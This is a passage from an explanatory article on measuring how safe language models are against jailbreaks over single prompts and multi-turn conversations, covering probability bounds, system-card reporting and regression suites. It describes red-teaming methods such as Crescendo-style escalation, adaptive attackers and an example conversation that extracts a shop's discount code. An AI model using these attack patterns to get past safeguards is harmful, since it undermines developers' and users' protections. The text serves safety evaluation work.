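Even an accurate harm rate for single replies isn't enough to determine how safe a whole conversation is. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe and the turns are independent, the chance that every reply is safe is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%, over ten turns and about 61% over 50.

If the failure rate is 1% in every turn, assuming that turns fail independently gives nearly the lowest possible share of safe conversations. If the same 1% of conversations failed in every turn and the rest never failed, 99% of ten-turn conversations would be safe. The greater danger is that the rate changes during the conversation. If an attacker raised it by one percentage point per turn, from 1% in the first to 10% in the tenth, and turns were still independent, only 57% of conversations would stay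 safe.

The *TRACE* safety training paper (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the attacker of the same name, gives a version that doesn't need independence. If the chance of failure in each turn, given no earlier failure, is at least $p$, then the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. The paper also includes a proof that a model's training loss on single prompts can't, without further assumptions, put a useful upper limit on its risk in conversation. Two models can have the same loss while one is always safe in conversation and the other fails in every turn.

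An upper limit on the risk over a conversation requires a worst-case limit for each turn. In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues proposed such limits in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. If a model stays safe in the next turn with probability at least $p$, from any safe state of the conversation and whatever the attacker sends, it stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. This holds for adaptive attackers too, but with $p = 0.95$ it guarantees only a 60% chance of staying safe over ten turns and 36% over 20.

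Liu and colleagues improve the guarantee with two assumptions about how conversations develop. They group similar states into "modes" and set separate minimum safety levels for staying in a mode and for moving between modes. In their example, a 20-turn conversation has 17 turns within a mode, each at least 98% safe, and three moves between modes, each at least 70% safe. The guarantee is $0.98^{17}\times0.7^3$, or about 24%, compared with 12% when every turn is assigned a worst case of 90%.

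Their other assumption, *safety persistence*, is that with probability at least $\beta$, a turn leaves the conversation safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The guarantee then becomes $\beta^k$, which still shrinks exponentially with the number of turns, but more slowly than $p^k$ if $\beta$ is larger than $p$. Liu and colleagues also construct a system without memory, in which every turn has the same chance of failure regardless of what came before, and show that $p^k$ is exact for it. So no general method can improve on $p^k$ without assumptions of this kind.

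For GPT-4o, the certified probability of staying safe was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. In tests with Crescendo-style attacks, the model stayed safe in 78% and 62% of conversations, respectively. These results can't confirm that the guarantee holds for such attacks, because it covers only changes of up to five characters in a message, and Crescendo changes the meaning of the requests. The method also found its modes in harmless conversations and estimated each mode's safety from 100 samples, using a judge based on refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. An attacker could lead the conversation to a topic or situation that none of those samples covered.

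A claim about ten-turn conversations needs tests with ten-turn conversations, each counted as one trial. If 299 independent conversations against a stated attacker contain no harmful reply, the tester can reject a failure rate of 1% per conversation at the usual 95% confidence level. To support the same claim with single prompts, the tester would have to reject a rate of about 0.1% per turn, which takes 2,995 prompts with no harmful replies. The target gives about 3,000 replies either way, but a tester who uses single prompts must also assume that the tenth turn is as safe as the first.

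## How to report results and use both kinds of test

Readers can make the calculations in the last two sections only if developers publish the numbers that go into them, and few have done so. In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta described new models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of both failures and trials. She doesn't name it, but it is presumably Claude 2's four flagged prompts out of 328. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were.

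### What developers publish now

Newer *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models, contain more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a fixed and an adaptive jailbreak test, which OpenAI ran without the filters that protect the finished product. For the fixed test, attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity meant to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of prompts that each model refused, with a 95% interval.

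In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI plots the results against the attacker's budget, so readers can see how each model does against both casual and persistent attackers. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it resists all $n$, so its pass rate is 100% minus the best-of-$n$ success rate. According to Bao Yilong's (2026) Chinese news report on OpenAI's October card, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested.

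OpenAI's description of the two Astra tests doesn't include the number of prompts or conversations, the turn limit or the judge's error rates. An interval can partly make up for a missing count. If a model refuses a share $p$ of the prompts and the 95% interval is $p \pm w$, the number of prompts is roughly

$$n \approx p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2.$$

In a separate article about Astra, OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An interval of ±2 points around 91.5% would imply about 750 requests, and ±5 points about 120. But this calculation gives only the number of requests used in the formula, which overstates the evidence if many of the requests are related.

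Two prompt injection results in the Astra card show why readers also need to know what unit a failure rate uses. In OpenAI's test with GPT-Red's injections, Astra failed on 0.21% of queries. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks from its own contests, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan's figure is about 40 times as high, but it covers 15 attempts rather than a single query, and the two tests used different attacks.

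For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Readers can't tell from this how many conversations included a violation. If 5% of the messages in a set of ten-turn conversations broke the rules, anywhere from 5% to 50% of the conversations could include a violation.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 reports results from both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Anthropic also writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. How strongly this suggests that no such jailbreak exists depends on how many campaigns the testers ran, how long each lasted, and whether the same attackers would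 have found such a jailbreak in a model known to have one.

Official guidance apparently doesn't require these details. According to Conley and Chang, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and its supplement on generative AI call for adversarial testing. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require robustness and cybersecurity tests for high-risk systems from December 2027. Conley and Chang say none of these texts specifies whether to test with single prompts or conversations, or how to break down the results. If they are right, a developer could satisfy all three by running a fixed suite and reporting one percentage.

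### Proposals for better reports

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to settle what a success rate means before they compare any. They make four recommendations:

- Define what the test measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
- Choose probabilities that are worth comparing and would support the intended conclusion.
- Check that a model which complied with each prompt would really be doing something forbidden.
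- Report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method, and correct the success rates if the differences are large.

The first two take little more than careful thought, and the third takes someone who knows the policy and has time to read the prompts. The fourth can take a lot of labour. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and five conversational strategies, so labelling 100 replies for each combination of model and method would mean 9,000 labels, or 150 hours of work at a minute each.

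Chouldechova and colleagues add that a faulty comparison is often impossible to repair later unless the testers kept very detailed logs. Existing logs weren't good enough for their own paper, so they had to run new experiments. Saving every message, reply, setting and verdict takes much less work than rerunning experiments, and would let other researchers apply a different judge or calculate the one-shot rate from a best-of-$N$ test.

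Their four recommendations are mainly about bias, and a test with only 20 prompts could meet them all. Kaur's reporting template covers sample size. It has 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and each category of harm, or 264 entries per model with AILuminate's 12 hazards.

Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires, but this is true only of the counts and the bounds. Laboratories can't estimate the correlation between trials from a clean test, and they need separate campaigns against a positive control and an acceptable model to measure the two detection rates.

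The template also has two flaws. It has no field for the judge, even though Kaur stresses elsewhere that the harm rate depends on the scoring rule. Its formula for the effective sample size uses the number of replies per prompt as the group size, so if a suite has one reply per prompt, the formula counts every prompt as an independent sample, even if the prompts are ten paraphrases of each of 52 requests.

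Several other fields can be calculated from the rest. The table is a shorter version that keeps the fields most likely to change a conclusion and adds the target, the budget and the judge.

| Field | What to state | How it can change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The forbidden behaviours and the source of the prompts | Complying with some prompts may do no harm |
| Target | Version, hidden instructions, settings and filters | A filter can hide a weakness in the model |
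| Attacker and budget | Who writes the messages, what they remember, and the limits on turns, retries, restarts and calls | One attempt and 392 attempts give very different rates |
| Judge | The criterion, and the error rates on this target | False alarms can outnumber real failures |
| Unit of trial | Prompt, reply, conversation or campaign | Ten campaigns of 100 messages are only ten trials |
| Counts | Failures, trials, replies per prompt and groups of related prompts | Zero out of five and zero out of 520 are both 0% |
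| Bound | The 95% upper bound and the correlation it assumes | Related prompts can more than triple the bound |
| Detection rates | How often the procedure succeeds against a faulty model and an acceptable one | A weak attacker's failure is weak evidence of safety |
| Claim | What the result supports and what it leaves out | Single prompts don't test conversations |

Even a complete report can't reveal a weakness that no attacker looked for, or stop a developer from choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results. Kaur therefore also proposes that developers publish their harm categories, sampling plan and release criteria before the test, and that independent evaluators assess whether the design suits the claim.

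Conley and Chang focus more on release decisions. They suggest that developers publish multi-turn success rates for each of five families of attack strategy. Before a release, the developer would check the three procedures (ways of wording a prompt) and the three types of content with the highest failure rates, and could hold the model back if any had worsened by more than three percentage points. A person would also review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

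Success rates by strategy are useful because two models with the same average can have different weaknesses, but precise rates require many attacks. Cisco ran about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, or about 93 per strategy, which gives a margin of error of about ±9 points for a success rate of 25%. Reducing it to ±3 points would take about 800 independent attacks per strategy, or 4,000 per model. The results by topic are much less precise, since most topics had only five attacks per model, and five failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%. Conley and Chang use the topic results only to decide where to test further.

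The three-point threshold would probably cause many false alarms. Conley and Chang chose it because it exceeds the largest margin of error for any model's single-prompt rate, ±2.11 points. But that margin is for all 2,006 prompts, and each procedure or content type includes only some of them. Suppose one of these groups has 100 prompts, the true failure rate is 30% for both the old and the new model, and their results are independent. The measured rate would still rise by more than three points about 30% of the time. With six such independent groups, at least one would trigger a review in nearly nine out of ten releases. Larger groups would reduce false alarms, as would comparing the two models prompt by prompt.

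The threshold can also miss real problems. A model that got two points worse with every release would never exceed it, and neither would one that always failed on 40% of the prompts in a group.

The rule about 15-point gaps flags eight of Cisco's 15 models, including the three Nova models that did better in conversation. It doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose failure rate was five times as high in the multi-turn test but only nine points higher. It also wouldn't flag a model that failed 80% of the time in both tests. A large gap is a good reason to investigate, especially if both tests use the same goals, but developers also need a maximum acceptable failure rate for each test.

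### One result, written twice

Suppose a company tests its chatbot and announces: "No harmful replies in 520 prompts." With independent prompts and a perfect judge, this gives the 0.57% upper bound calculated earlier. A fuller report of the same imaginary test might read:

> Testers sent 520 prompts asking for help with fraud to version 4.1 of the chatbot, with its usual hidden instructions and no output filter. Staff wrote the prompts, ten wordings of each of 52 requests, without seeing the chatbot's replies. Each prompt went to a new chat and received one reply at the default settings. A language model with a written rubric judged the replies and flagged none. In a separate check, the judge flagged 90 of 100 replies from this chatbot that people had labelled harmful. Earlier tests suggest a correlation of about 0.5 between results for different wordings of the same request. On that assumption,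 the harm rate for prompts of this kind is below 2.2%, with 95% confidence. The test does not cover conversations, or attackers who rewrite a request after a refusal.

Allowing for both the judge's missed cases and the related wordings raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 2.2%, nearly four times as high. The missed cases alone would raise it to 0.64% ($0.57/0.9$), and the related wordings alone would raise it to 1.96%, using the beta-binomial model from the previous section.

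A report of an adaptive test should include the same information. If 20 fresh campaigns, each with up to three conversations of ten turns, all fail to get help with fraud, the chance that such a campaign succeeds is below 14%. This bound is much looser than 2.2%, but it applies to a far more determined attacker. The company should publish both figures, since neither can be calculated from the other.

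### Turning new failures into lasting tests

Live attackers are good at finding failures. A developer can save their successful attacks in a fixed suite, which is good for checking whether a known failure has returned. Suppose the online shop's tester gets the discount code by asking about its monthly changes. Someone at the shop first reads the conversation to confirm that the code is real. The shop then replays the tester's messages 20 times, because replies vary, and gets the code 12 times.

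That count determines how many times to replay the attack after a repair. With a 60% success rate, a single replay would fail 40% of the time even if the repair had done nothing. Five replays would all fail only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5$), so five failures are good evidence that this conversation no longer works as an attack.

The shop also writes other versions of the conversation and shows only some of them to the people repairing the assistant. If the repaired assistant resists the versions they saw but not the ones they didn't, it has probably learnt to recognise particular wordings. The suite should also include some harmless questions about staff benefits, in case the assistant now refuses to discuss them.

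Finally, new testers who know about the repair run fresh campaigns. If they get the code another way, the repair was too narrow, and the team adds the new conversation to the suite. The team can then run the saved attacks overnight after every update and keep the more expensive live campaigns for major changes.

OpenAI followed much of this procedure for GPT-6 Astra. It reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of attacks with its latest automated attackers. Half the prompts in its fixed test came from an attacker that had produced no training data for Astra. This split is most informative when each half is scored separately, because a combined refusal rate of 90% could mean 99% against the familiar attacker and 81% against the other.

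The attackers in OpenAI's multi-turn test were also new to Astra and quite different from those used in training. Astra's improvement on that test is therefore better evidence of general robustness than its lead over older models on the fixed prompts. OpenAI says it expected the older models to score lower on the fixed prompts, since these were designed to defeat them. This effect can be large, as it was when Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks on models other than the one the attacks had originally beaten.

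SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fix made after outside testing. SecureBio, which works on preventing biological threats, received early access to the model on October 26. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in a SecureBio benchmark that asks for help evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30 and received OpenAI's updated variants on November 6. The updated variant without the filters refused every request in that benchmark.

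Variants with all the production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. But the retest used the same task that had revealed the problem, so it shows only that OpenAI fixed the model's behaviour on that task within about a week. Testers would need new attacks to find out how far the fix extends.

A suite also needs maintenance as models improve. For its GPT-5.2 card in December 2025, OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all its models had consistently handled safely, because scores on the full set were close to the maximum. This makes sense for measuring progress, but a regression suite should keep such prompts because they can show a new model failing where earlier ones succeeded. Adding new attacks makes old and new scores hard to compare. Anthropic updated one of its multi-turn suites for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up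 with changes in attackers' behaviour. After such a change, a developer has to run the previous model on the new version too, or it can't tell whether a different score comes from the model or the suite.
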